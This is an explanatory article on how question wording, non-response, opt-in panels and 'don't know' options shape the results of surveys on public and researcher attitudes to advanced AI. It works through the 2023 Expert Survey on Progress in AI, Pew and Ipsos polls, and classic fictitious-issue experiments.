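# Wording Effects and Response Problems in Surveys of Attitudes to Advanced AI

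## How a survey question about advanced AI gets its answer

Surveys of attitudes to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) record how people feel about the technology, what they expect of it and what they want governments to do about it. Some cover the general public, and others cover the researchers who build AI systems. Journalists and policymakers mostly quote the results as single figures, such as the share of adults who are worried or the year by which machines will outdo human workers. Each figure depends on who took part, how they understood the question and which answers they could choose. A survey artefact is a feature of the results that comes from how people were questioned or sampled rather than from what they think. Methodologists have studied artefacts for decades in surveys on politics and health. Advanced AI is a harder case because the term covers both systems already in daily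 use and systems that nobody has built.

### Two polls from 2025

In March and April 2025 the polling company Ipsos (2025) surveyed about 1,000 American adults online, and 42% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", while 41% disagreed. In June the Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally both. Respondents were almost evenly split in the Ipsos survey, but in Pew's the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited five to one.

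Both results can be right, because the two organisations asked different questions. Ipsos asked people to judge products and services, while Pew asked how they felt about a trend. Someone may find a translation app useful on balance and still be uneasy about where the technology is going. Other answers in the Ipsos survey support this reading. Among the same American respondents, 64% agreed that AI products made them nervous, and only 38% agreed that such products made them excited. The feelings of the Ipsos sample therefore lean the same way as those of Pew's, and the contrast can be explained without assuming that Ipsos surveyed more optimistic people.

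Answers also depend on what the question asks people to judge. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 Americans, also asked respondents to weigh benefits against drawbacks, but of AI "for society". There 25% saw more benefits, 36% saw more drawbacks, 20% saw about equal amounts, and 19% did not know. Pew asked respondents to rate the risks and benefits for society separately, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks high and 25% rated the benefits high. Concern still outweighed excitement when the Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question a year later, with 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, compared the Ipsos and Pew results and interviewed people about what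 they had pictured (see the discussion of the word "AI" below).

### The main surveys

Pew's figures come from its American Trends Panel, a standing group recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. The Ipsos AI Monitor covers 30 countries and had 23,216 respondents in 2025, most of them surveyed online. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early academic survey of American adults in 2018, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in public use. The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks Americans' views on the moral standing and risks of AI systems. The usual source for researchers' opinions is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Its design is discussed under non-response.

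In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies that appeared between 2014 and 2023. They warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that AI is a "varied and shifting concept".

### Four steps from question to answer

The standard account of how people answer survey questions goes back to the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, who set it out in a 1984 paper in *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski developed it in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). In this account, a respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgement and fit that judgement to the options offered. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the parts of each step. Understanding, for instance, includes linking the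 key terms to concepts, and the last step includes editing the answer before giving it.

Tourangeau's own example is a question about whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. People may take "two weeks" to mean the last fourteen days or this calendar week plus the one before. They may forget a visit, or remember it but get the date wrong. They may also remember a visit correctly but leave it out because it embarrasses them. These are all errors about a real event, so a researcher could in principle detect them by checking the doctor's records.

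AI surveys include questions like "How likely is it that superintelligent AI will escape human control within twenty years?"

Understanding the question is already difficult. Tourangeau noted from earlier research that even a common phrase such as "energy crisis" meant different things to different groups of people. "Superintelligent" doesn't refer to a familiar object, so one respondent may think of a better chatbot and another of a robot from a film. "Escape human control" could mean a program copying itself to other computers, or a society that has come to depend on machines it no longer understands. Respondents who interpret a question differently from how its author intended usually don't notice.

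Recall is also a problem, since nobody has a memory of the event. Respondents think of a substitute instead, such as a headline, a film plot or last week's session with a chatbot. Tourangeau reviewed psychological work on the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. It leads people to overestimate how often rare but memorable events happen. For an event without precedent, the available examples depend on news coverage, films and the respondent's own use of AI.

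At the judgement step, the respondent forms an answer from what they have recalled. Tourangeau suggested that people with no settled opinion on a topic take the one or two items that happen to come to mind, perhaps a cliché, work out which side each supports and combine them. Other items may come to mind next time. Numerical estimates are also prone to "anchoring", in which people start from a figure at hand and adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, people asked to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 in their heads gave higher answers than people given 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and both groups fell well short of the correct product. The "twenty years" in the AI question could arguably act as an anchor too.

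Fitting a judgement to the options offered can distort even a clear view. Someone who thinks AI's benefits and drawbacks are about equal has to disagree with the Ipsos statement if they take it literally, and is then counted in the 41% with people who think the drawbacks are larger. YouGov offered a separate option for this opinion, and a fifth of its respondents chose it. Agree/disagree formats also call for caution more generally. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) favours options that name what is being measured, such as "very likely" or "very unlikely" for a likelihood. Respondents also edit their answers, and some report an opinion only to avoid the small embarrassment of having none.

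The four steps are more useful for sorting errors than for describing literally how people think. Tourangeau himself acknowledged that people sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question. A later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018), added two accounts that cover what the model neglects. One is satisficing, in which respondents with little motivation settle for an answer that is good enough. The other treats the survey as a conversation, in which people infer from the setting what the questioner wants to know.

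### Terms

The table gives the basic vocabulary. The examples are made up, except for the loan application, which comes from Pew's 2025 survey.

| Term | Meaning | In a survey about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit non-response | An invited person does not take the survey at all | A machine-learning researcher deletes the invitation to a survey on AI timelines |
| Item non-response | A person takes the survey but skips a question or answers "don't know" | A respondent reports using chatbots daily and leaves the question on human extinction blank |
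| Wording effect | A change in answers that a change in the words of a question causes | Support for a policy differs between "pause AI" and "ban AI" |
| Split-ballot experiment | A survey in which random halves or groups get different versions of a question | One half reads "AI", the other "computer programs that learn" |
| Referent | The thing a respondent has in mind when reading a term | A respondent reads "AI" and thinks of ChatGPT |
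| Verbal vignette | A short written description of a situation that respondents then judge | Respondents imagine applying for a loan and learning that an AI program will decide |
| Illustrated scenario | A situation that drawings, photographs or comic panels show, with or without text | The same loan application as a strip of comic panels |

By these definitions, the contrast between Ipsos and Pew suggests a wording effect but does not establish one. The two surveys also differ in date, recruitment and age range, since Ipsos surveyed no one over 74. Only a split-ballot experiment holds such things constant. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a famous one from the Cold War that varied only what came before the question. In one half of the sample, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The other half was first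 asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most favoured, and 73% were then willing to let communist reporters in. Random assignment had made the two halves alike, so the 36-point difference must come from the questionnaire.

### Random error and bias

A survey result can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error comes from chance in who is sampled, so another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different figure. Bias shifts the results of every such sample in the same direction.

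Random error shrinks as the sample grows. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual margin of error is 1.96 times that. If half the sample gives an answer, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, 1.4 points with 5,000 and 0.2 points with 250,000. Pew reports a margin of 1.6 points for its 5,023 respondents, slightly more than the formula gives, because weighting a sample to match the population reduces precision.

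This formula does not include bias. Statisticians combine bias and sampling error in the mean squared error, which is the variance (the standard error squared) plus the bias squared. Suppose a survey overstates concern about AI by five points because unworried people ignored the invitation. The square root of the mean squared error is about 5.2 points with 1,000 respondents and 5.0 with 250,000. The extra 249,000 interviews reduce the error by only about 0.2 points, but they shrink the published margin of error so much that the survey looks far more accurate than it is.

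*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares two online surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week, with the official count of people who had received a first dose. Both surveys overestimated the count, and the larger one was further off. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters replace the usual margin of error with a "total margin of error", which allows for bias because it is based on the largest possible mean squared error.

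Misreading a question can bias a survey's results, and a larger sample does not correct this. If most people take "AI" to mean chatbots when the author meant machines more capable than any human, they will do so however many are surveyed. Careless answers can also distort the results. If a fifth of respondents choose at random between two options and the rest split 80 to 20, the survey will show a split of 74 to 26 on average, whatever the sample size.

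### Testing an answer that has no true value

An official count showed that the vaccination surveys were wrong. Forecasts about AI can eventually be checked in a similar way, at least if they name a date for a well-defined event, but there is no such record for attitudes. Bond (2022) writes in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research* that there can be no fully objective measurement of how people perceive their world. If a question prompts someone to form an opinion on the spot, the survey has helped to create the opinion it reports.

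Political scientists have long disagreed about how much of an attitude there is for a survey to measure. Zaller and Feldman start from interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions twice, six months apart, in 1980. On relations with Russia and on government services, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had attributed such instability to "non-attitudes" in 1964, arguing that many people have no real view and pick an option more or less at random, to be polite. Christopher Achen and others replied that most people do have stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. They argue that most people have conflicting considerations on most issues and answer from whichever are uppermost in their minds at that moment.

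If Achen is right, a researcher can get closer to people's underlying attitude toward AI by averaging several questions. If Zaller and Feldman are right, there may be no single attitude behind the Ipsos and Pew figures, only a mix of hopes and worries, and each question brings different ones to mind.

Researchers have no true value to compare answers with, so they rely on three kinds of test. The first is whether answers agree across different wordings of the same question. Agreement is reassuring, though both wordings may share a fault, and disagreement counts against a result only if the wordings were supposed to mean the same thing. In a modest example, Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions say only "artificial intelligence". The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited was 37% under the old wording and 38% under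 the new one in 2022, then rose to 52% by August 2023 with no further change in wording. The new wording is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

Stability over time is another test of survey answers, but it is hard to apply to questions about AI. An answer that changes within a week, with no news in between, was probably never firm. Over a year, however, the technology changes, so a change of mind may be sensible. A steady total also doesn't prove that individual opinions are steady. The share of concerned Americans in Pew's surveys has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, but many people could have switched sides in both directions. Even when a person's answers are stable, they may not address the intended question, because the person may misread a term the same way every time.

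In a cognitive interview, respondents say aloud what they think a question means as they answer it, which can reveal misreadings that don't show up in survey percentages. Their reports are useful but not conclusive. Tourangeau's 1984 review cited findings that people often explain their own behaviour using common-sense ideas about why anyone would act that way, and have little private access to the actual cause. A respondent's account of what "AI" brought to mind a minute ago is probably more reliable than an account of why it led to a particular answer.

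## Who does not take part, and how far that can shift the result

The latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from 2024, has 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It also describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 edition. How well a survey of any size represents researchers depends on how many ignored the invitation and whether their opinions differ from those of the researchers who answered. AI Impacts has published a detailed account of its recruitment in 2023, from which we can work out how large the error in that edition could be.

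### The formula and its limits

Suppose that a share *r* of the people invited to a survey respond. Let *p*₁ be the share of respondents who hold some view, and *p*₀ the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share among everyone invited is then

*p* = *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀

The published figure is *p*₁, and non-response bias is the gap between the two:

*p*₁ − *p* = (1 − *r*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

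The bias from non-response equals the share of people who did not respond, multiplied by the difference between the percentages of respondents and non-respondents who hold a given view. A survey with a 70% response rate is therefore 6 points out if the two groups differ by 20 points, while one with a 15% response rate has no such bias if they do not differ. Researchers know the response rate but hardly ever know how non-respondents would have answered.

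The 2023 ESPAI had a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that on one of three wordings (compared in a later section), 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These respondents make up 0.15 × 47%, or about 7%, of everyone invited. The true figure for everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 7%, if no non-respondent shared this view, to about 92%, if all of them did.

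| Non-respondents who give at least a 10% chance | Share among everyone invited | Bias in the published 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 40 points too high |
| 30% | 33% | 14 points too high |
| 47% | 47% | none |
| 60% | 58% | 11 points too low |
| 100% | 92% | 45 points too low |

The first and last rows are implausible, but they show how little the data establish without an assumption about the missing 85%. The same arithmetic applies to any claim about a majority. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When a survey's response rate is below 50%, even a unanimous result cannot prove that a majority of the people invited hold a view without some assumption about those who did not respond.

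Such assumptions are easier to judge as differences in willingness to take part. If people who hold a view are *k* times as likely to respond as people who do not, the true share is

*p* = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *k* × (1 − *p*₁))

The 33% in the table corresponds to a *k* of about 1.8, with 22% of the worried researchers responding and 12% of the rest. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be 31%, and if they were three times as likely, 23%. In the online discussion under AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, a defender of the survey called a twofold or threefold effect implausibly large. Whether an effect of that size is plausible depends on what the researchers knew when they decided whether to respond.

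### What the invitation gave away

For the 2023 edition, Grace and her colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences and in one journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. 3,270 researchers opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished it. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent.

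The team tried to prevent people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Before the main mailing, the team ran two pilots, each with 5% of the addresses. It offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and offered the other nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot. Everyone also received an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

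Fifty dollars for about 15 minutes should attract people with no particular interest in the subject. If it does, it reduces both parts of the formula: the share who do not take part and the difference between them and those who do. Comparing answers from the two pilots could in principle test this, but each pilot had only about 1,000 addresses. Even with 150 respondents in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, so the comparison would detect only a very large effect.

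Although the emails were vague, they included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier editions of the survey, which had attracted a lot of press coverage. A curious recipient could therefore work out what the survey was about.

Researchers could also open the survey, look at the questions and leave without answering. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they could see up to three pages before having to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. A total of 492 people left at this stage. If all of them would have given less than a 10% chance, the 47% would fall to 40% among the people who opened the survey, which is the lowest this group could bring it. This limit does not cover the roughly 15,000 researchers who never opened the survey, who account for most of the uncertainty.

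### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and her colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked them up in public sources. They compared the two groups by gender, region, the year they began a PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract understates these differences by describing most groups' response rates as similar. The shortfall of nearly 40% among industry researchers is large, and it matters especially in a survey about where the technology is going, because companies build many of the most advanced systems.

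Still, imbalances like these have a fairly small effect on the overall results. Women were about one in ten of the researchers. If they were 10% of non-respondents and 6.6% of respondents, the sample has about 3 percentage points too few women. Even if women and men differed by 20 points on some question, correcting the imbalance would move the overall result by about 0.6 points. If 30% of non-respondents work in industry, the sample has about 10 points too few industry researchers, and a 20-point difference of opinion would shift the result by about 2 points. Both shifts are much smaller than the 14 points in the table. The 20-point differences and the 30% are made up for illustration.

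The direction of the error also depends on which group is under-represented. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than others did, and AI Impacts reports that they gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. They were under-represented, so a more balanced sample would have produced earlier forecasts and higher estimates of risk. Women were also under-represented, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Citation counts had no statistically significant effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, but that test had only 50 to 60 people in each quarter of the citation range and could have missed a moderate difference.

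Demographic checks of this kind cannot detect selection by opinion within a group. Two industry researchers might be the same age and sex, have trained in the same country and have the same number of citations, yet one finds questions about the future of AI fascinating and the other thinks they are a waste of time. If only the first responds, the sample still looks balanced on every characteristic that Grace and her colleagues looked up. Weighting the data to restore the correct share of industry researchers wouldn't fix this, because it would count the first researcher more heavily without adding the second one's views.

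### The dispute over the 2023 survey

Critics of the ESPAI object to its low response rate, and many also distrust the people behind it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has ties to researchers who work on those dangers. People who recognised the organisers might have expected questions about catastrophe, and this might have affected whether they took part.

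Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 online surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, and its results suggest a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The comparison is a fair answer to the criticism that the team recruited poorly, but it is a weak defence against the charge of bias, because the formula for nonresponse bias does not depend on other surveys' response rates.

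Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, which suggests that few people decided whether to respond based on who was asking. A funder's preferences seem more likely to affect the choice and wording of questions than who responds. The team has been open about those choices, registering its plans for 2023 in advance and publishing the questions and anonymised data.

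Some critics would instead have invited a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paid each respondent $100. At $50 each, the 2,778 respondents cost about $139,000. The same sum would pay 1,389 respondents $100 each, which is 35% of a sample of 4,000. Random error would grow slightly, to a margin of about 2.6 points. The multiplier in the bias formula would fall from 0.85 to 0.65, so the same difference of opinion would bias the result by about a quarter less. That looks worthwhile if the higher fee raises the response rate that far.

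*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could be true even if the surveys also over-represent researchers who are alarmed. Someone who expects AI to change the world has more reason to answer than someone who expects modest tools, and may well see a larger chance of both great benefit and disaster. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If people with large expectations were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate the probability that researchers as a whole give to both.

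Grace's best evidence against the idea that committed worriers drive the results comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% answered "a great deal". Even if all of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar, removing them would lower the share giving such estimates only from 47% to about 41%. Among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate was 5%. This is the same as for the whole sample, so committed worriers cannot be producing the 5% median.

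This is a good argument, but it proves less than it seems to, because so many people give round numbers that medians in this survey hardly move. On the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median was 5% both times. The median could therefore be unchanged among the less interested even if the share giving 10% or more differed considerably.

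Even the respondents who had thought little about the subject had chosen to respond, and others who had thought just as little but found such questions silly may have deleted the email. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it was that many. If all of that 10% would have given less than a 10% chance, and the other non-respondents matched the respondents, the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 47% to 43%.

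The median could fall below 5% with a much smaller difference in response rates than the twofold or threefold effect that the survey's defender dismissed. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, they would be half of everyone invited, and any larger difference would push the median under 5%. Where the survey reports 47%, the available evidence makes a true share of around 40% easy to believe and one near 20% hard to believe. Either share would still contradict the idea that hardly anyone in the field is worried.

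### One London survey, two response rates

A summer 2024 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London gives a more positive impression. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the 4,260 researchers in the analysis saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. The team invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. People quote the response rate as either 7.6% or 4%, and both are correct, because the first counts everyone who started the survey and the second counts only those in the analysis.

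| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | London survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Completed | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts compares its own 15% response rate with the London survey's 4%, which makes its rate look about three and a half times as high. Measured at the same stage in both surveys, its rate was 2.3 times as high counting everyone who started and 2.7 times as high counting only those who finished. AI Impacts also criticises the exclusion of a fifth of the completed London surveys, but this improved the sample if the excluded respondents were people outside AI research. In that case, there were presumably many more like them among the 99,516, and the response rate among actual AI researchers would have been higher than 4%.

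The more serious criticism is that the London team does not appear to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. Only a narrow majority of its respondents saw more benefits than risks. If researchers with that view were just 1.2 times as likely to respond as the others, they would be half of those invited. It would take a much larger difference in response rates to erase the six-to-one lead of optimists over pessimists. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents also considered good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones.

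### Going after the missing answers

The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom tried this in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey of experts run in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to the hundred most cited people in the field that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered, and urged them to do so "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They later went back to 28 people who had not responded, and three answered.

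Three answers are too few to show what the people who first declined think. Even if none of the three held a certain view, more than 60% of similar people could still hold it. The three may also differ from the other 25, who declined twice.

A survey team can pick a few hundred non-respondents at random, put all its remaining effort into getting answers from them, and use those answers to represent the other non-respondents. AI Impacts already has a random sample of 589 non-respondents. If 60% of such a sample answered, the share of researchers about whom nothing is known would fall from 85% to 34%, and the range for the 47% figure would narrow from 85 points to 34. This would probably improve the survey's credibility more than several thousand additional self-selected respondents would.

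At the other extreme, some surveys make no attempt to reach uninterested people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Its first question was adapted from the ESPAI question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

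Self-selection is only one possible cause of the difference. The Harvard paper lists others: the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the question had an extra condition in brackets, people chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and human extinction are hardly a representative sample, and a headline about "what people at Harvard think" would be badly misleading. Giving the same survey to a random sample of Harvard students would show how much of the gap comes from who attended.

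### Who joins a survey panel

Most polls of the public use standing panels, whose members answer questions on many subjects, so people are rarely invited to give their views on AI alone. Anyone can join an opt-in panel such as YouGov's, usually for small rewards, and the pollster selects and weights members so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. A probability panel, such as Pew's, admits only people the pollster has picked at random. On subjects with official figures to compare against, Pew has found opt-in samples to be about twice as far off on average as probability samples. The same may hold for attitudes to AI, but that is only an inference.

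People selected at random can still decline to take part. When refusals at every stage since recruitment are counted, American probability panels typically have response rates of a few percent, well below that of the ESPAI. The two vaccination surveys that overestimated uptake had also invited people at random, one from among Facebook users and the other from addresses on the Census Bureau's list. Panels do have an advantage in surveys about AI, because their members joined without knowing that anyone would ask them about it. Their opinion of AI can therefore distort the result only if it is correlated with something that made them join.

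Comfort with technology may be one such thing. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters, in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. People who fill in online surveys for rewards probably also try new online tools sooner than other people. In an invented example, half of a panel uses AI, compared with 35% of the population, and 60% of users and 75% of non-users are concerned. The panel would then understate concern by about 2 points, though weighting by age and education would remove part of the error. Distrust could also lead panels to understate concern, if people who dislike giving data to technology companies avoid both chatbots and online panels.

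There is little evidence on whether this happens. Pollsters could get some cheaply by asking panel members whether they use AI and comparing the answers with those from a face-to-face survey with a high response rate. They could then weight by AI use as they do by education.

The size of a majority gives some idea of how much selection would be needed to produce it from an evenly split population. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026, each with its own wording, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. One of them was probably the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, with 64% according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If only half of the population held this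 view, a poll would find 55% if people who held it were 1.2 times as likely to take part as everyone else. The factor would have to be 1.8 for 64% and 3.3 for 77%. These differences would have to remain after weighting and exist among people who had joined for other reasons. Selection could plausibly account for the narrowest of these majorities but is unlikely to account for the widest.

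## "Don't know", skipped questions and opinions formed on the spot

Surveys also miss opinions through item non-response, when people who have a view skip the question or answer "don't know", perhaps because they are torn or in a hurry. The opposite error, when people with no view pick an answer anyway, is harder to spot because their answers look the same as those of people who have thought about the subject for years. Survey designers can reduce either error, but doing so usually increases the other. If "don't know" is easy to choose, some people who have an opinion will choose it, while requiring an answer leads some people without an opinion to form one on the spot.

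### Coin flips and imaginary laws

Philip Converse based the idea of non-attitudes on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Suppose that a share *s* of the public has a firm opinion and everyone else flips a coin each time. The share giving the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals 13/20 if *s* is 0.3. On these assumptions, 70% of the public were guessing. Half of the guessers, or 35% of the public, would have matched their earlier answer by luck, so guessers would outnumber people with firm opinions even among those who gave the same answer twice.

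*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) explains why Converse doubted that people had changed their minds between interviews. Real changes of mind should accumulate, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. The coin-flip model can also be tested. Under it, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. This was almost exactly true of a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and roughly true of the others. Smith accepts that many survey answers reflect no real opinion, but rejects the sharp division into firm believers and coin flippers because weak, confused and half-formed views lie in between.

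George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested more directly whether people answer without having an opinion, by asking about a law that did not exist. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* recounts that they told respondents "some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" and asked whether they agreed. According to Smith, 33% of a sample from the Cincinnati area took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real bills that almost nobody could have heard of, and 26% to 31% gave opinions.

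British respondents have been more cautious. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports that when YouGov asked them about the Act, 18% gave an opinion, split evenly for and against repeal. In *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), 15% gave an opinion on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill", neither of which existed. Another fifth to a quarter chose the middle option, "neither support nor oppose", which probably let many of them avoid admitting ignorance.

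Respondents base these answers partly on cues in the question. Some of Schuman and Presser's respondents apparently supported the Monetary Control Act because they wanted to curb inflation and assumed from its name that the act would do so. It actually dealt with bank regulation. When the Washington Post told respondents in 1995 that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats for repeal and Republicans against. The Huffington Post's *Americans Want To Repeal What?* reports that when the question named President Obama, Republicans were more than ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree.

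Survey respondents asked about an unfamiliar AI policy may well do the same. They guess what it is from its name or backers, then answer from an attitude they already have, such as distrust of technology companies. Their answers can express that attitude sincerely without being opinions of the policy.

People who are interested in a topic may also invent opinions about it. Earlier American studies found invented opinions mostly among people with less education. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith found them more often among people who said they were interested in politics, and less often among those who knew more about it. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about interest first, perhaps because people then wanted to live up to their answer. Asking people how closely they follow AI before asking what they think of it could have the same effect.

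### Offering a way out

Many people say "don't know" only if the question offers it. Smith reports that adding the option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment in which Americans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know without the option and 22.4% with it. Explicitly letting Americans say they had no opinion on the obscure and imaginary laws cut the share who took a side from about a third to about a tenth.

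Two polls from 2023 suggest how this can affect results about AI. AI Impacts lists both as YouGov polls on a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In one, 56% supported the pause and 20% opposed it, leaving 24% who did neither. In the other, 80% supported it and 19% opposed it, leaving 1%. Opposition was nearly the same in both, so it seems that nearly all the people who would otherwise have been undecided chose support. However, this was not a split-ballot experiment, so the difference may have other causes.

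The University of Pennsylvania's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) shows a similar contrast between two questions put to the same 1,330 people. It groups "don't know", "not sure" and refusals together. These made up 33% of responses on whether the federal government or the states should lead in regulating AI, but only 1% on whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate it. The second question is hardly easy enough to explain this gap, so most likely the first displayed a "not sure" option and the second did not. When YouGov (2026) asked whether AI should be more or less regulated, 11% were not sure. The 1% is therefore poor evidence that nearly every American has a view on how much regulation there should be.

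Offering a "don't know" option loses information, because many people who choose it have thoughts on the subject. In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers judged that 45% of those who said "don't know" were ambivalent rather than without an opinion. In American election studies from 1956 and 1960, ambivalent people made up roughly a third to two fifths of those who took no side. Others say "don't know" to keep an unpopular opinion private. An analyst who drops all these people makes the first of the two errors, which matters in surveys about AI because many people are torn about it.

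### Researchers who answer nearly everything

Skipping is a minor problem in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest figure for any question was 90%. By the same formula as for unit non-response, if 4% skip a question and differ from the rest by 50 points, the result is off by 2 points. If 10% skip it, the result is off by 5 points. Both errors are small compared with the error that could come from the 85% who never responded to the survey.

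Grace and colleagues assigned many of their survey's questions at random to keep it short, so a low number of answers doesn't necessarily mean that people skipped a question. Of the 2,778 respondents, 774 answered the question about when machines could do every occupation, but most of the others never saw it. Everyone received the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, and 2,704 answered.

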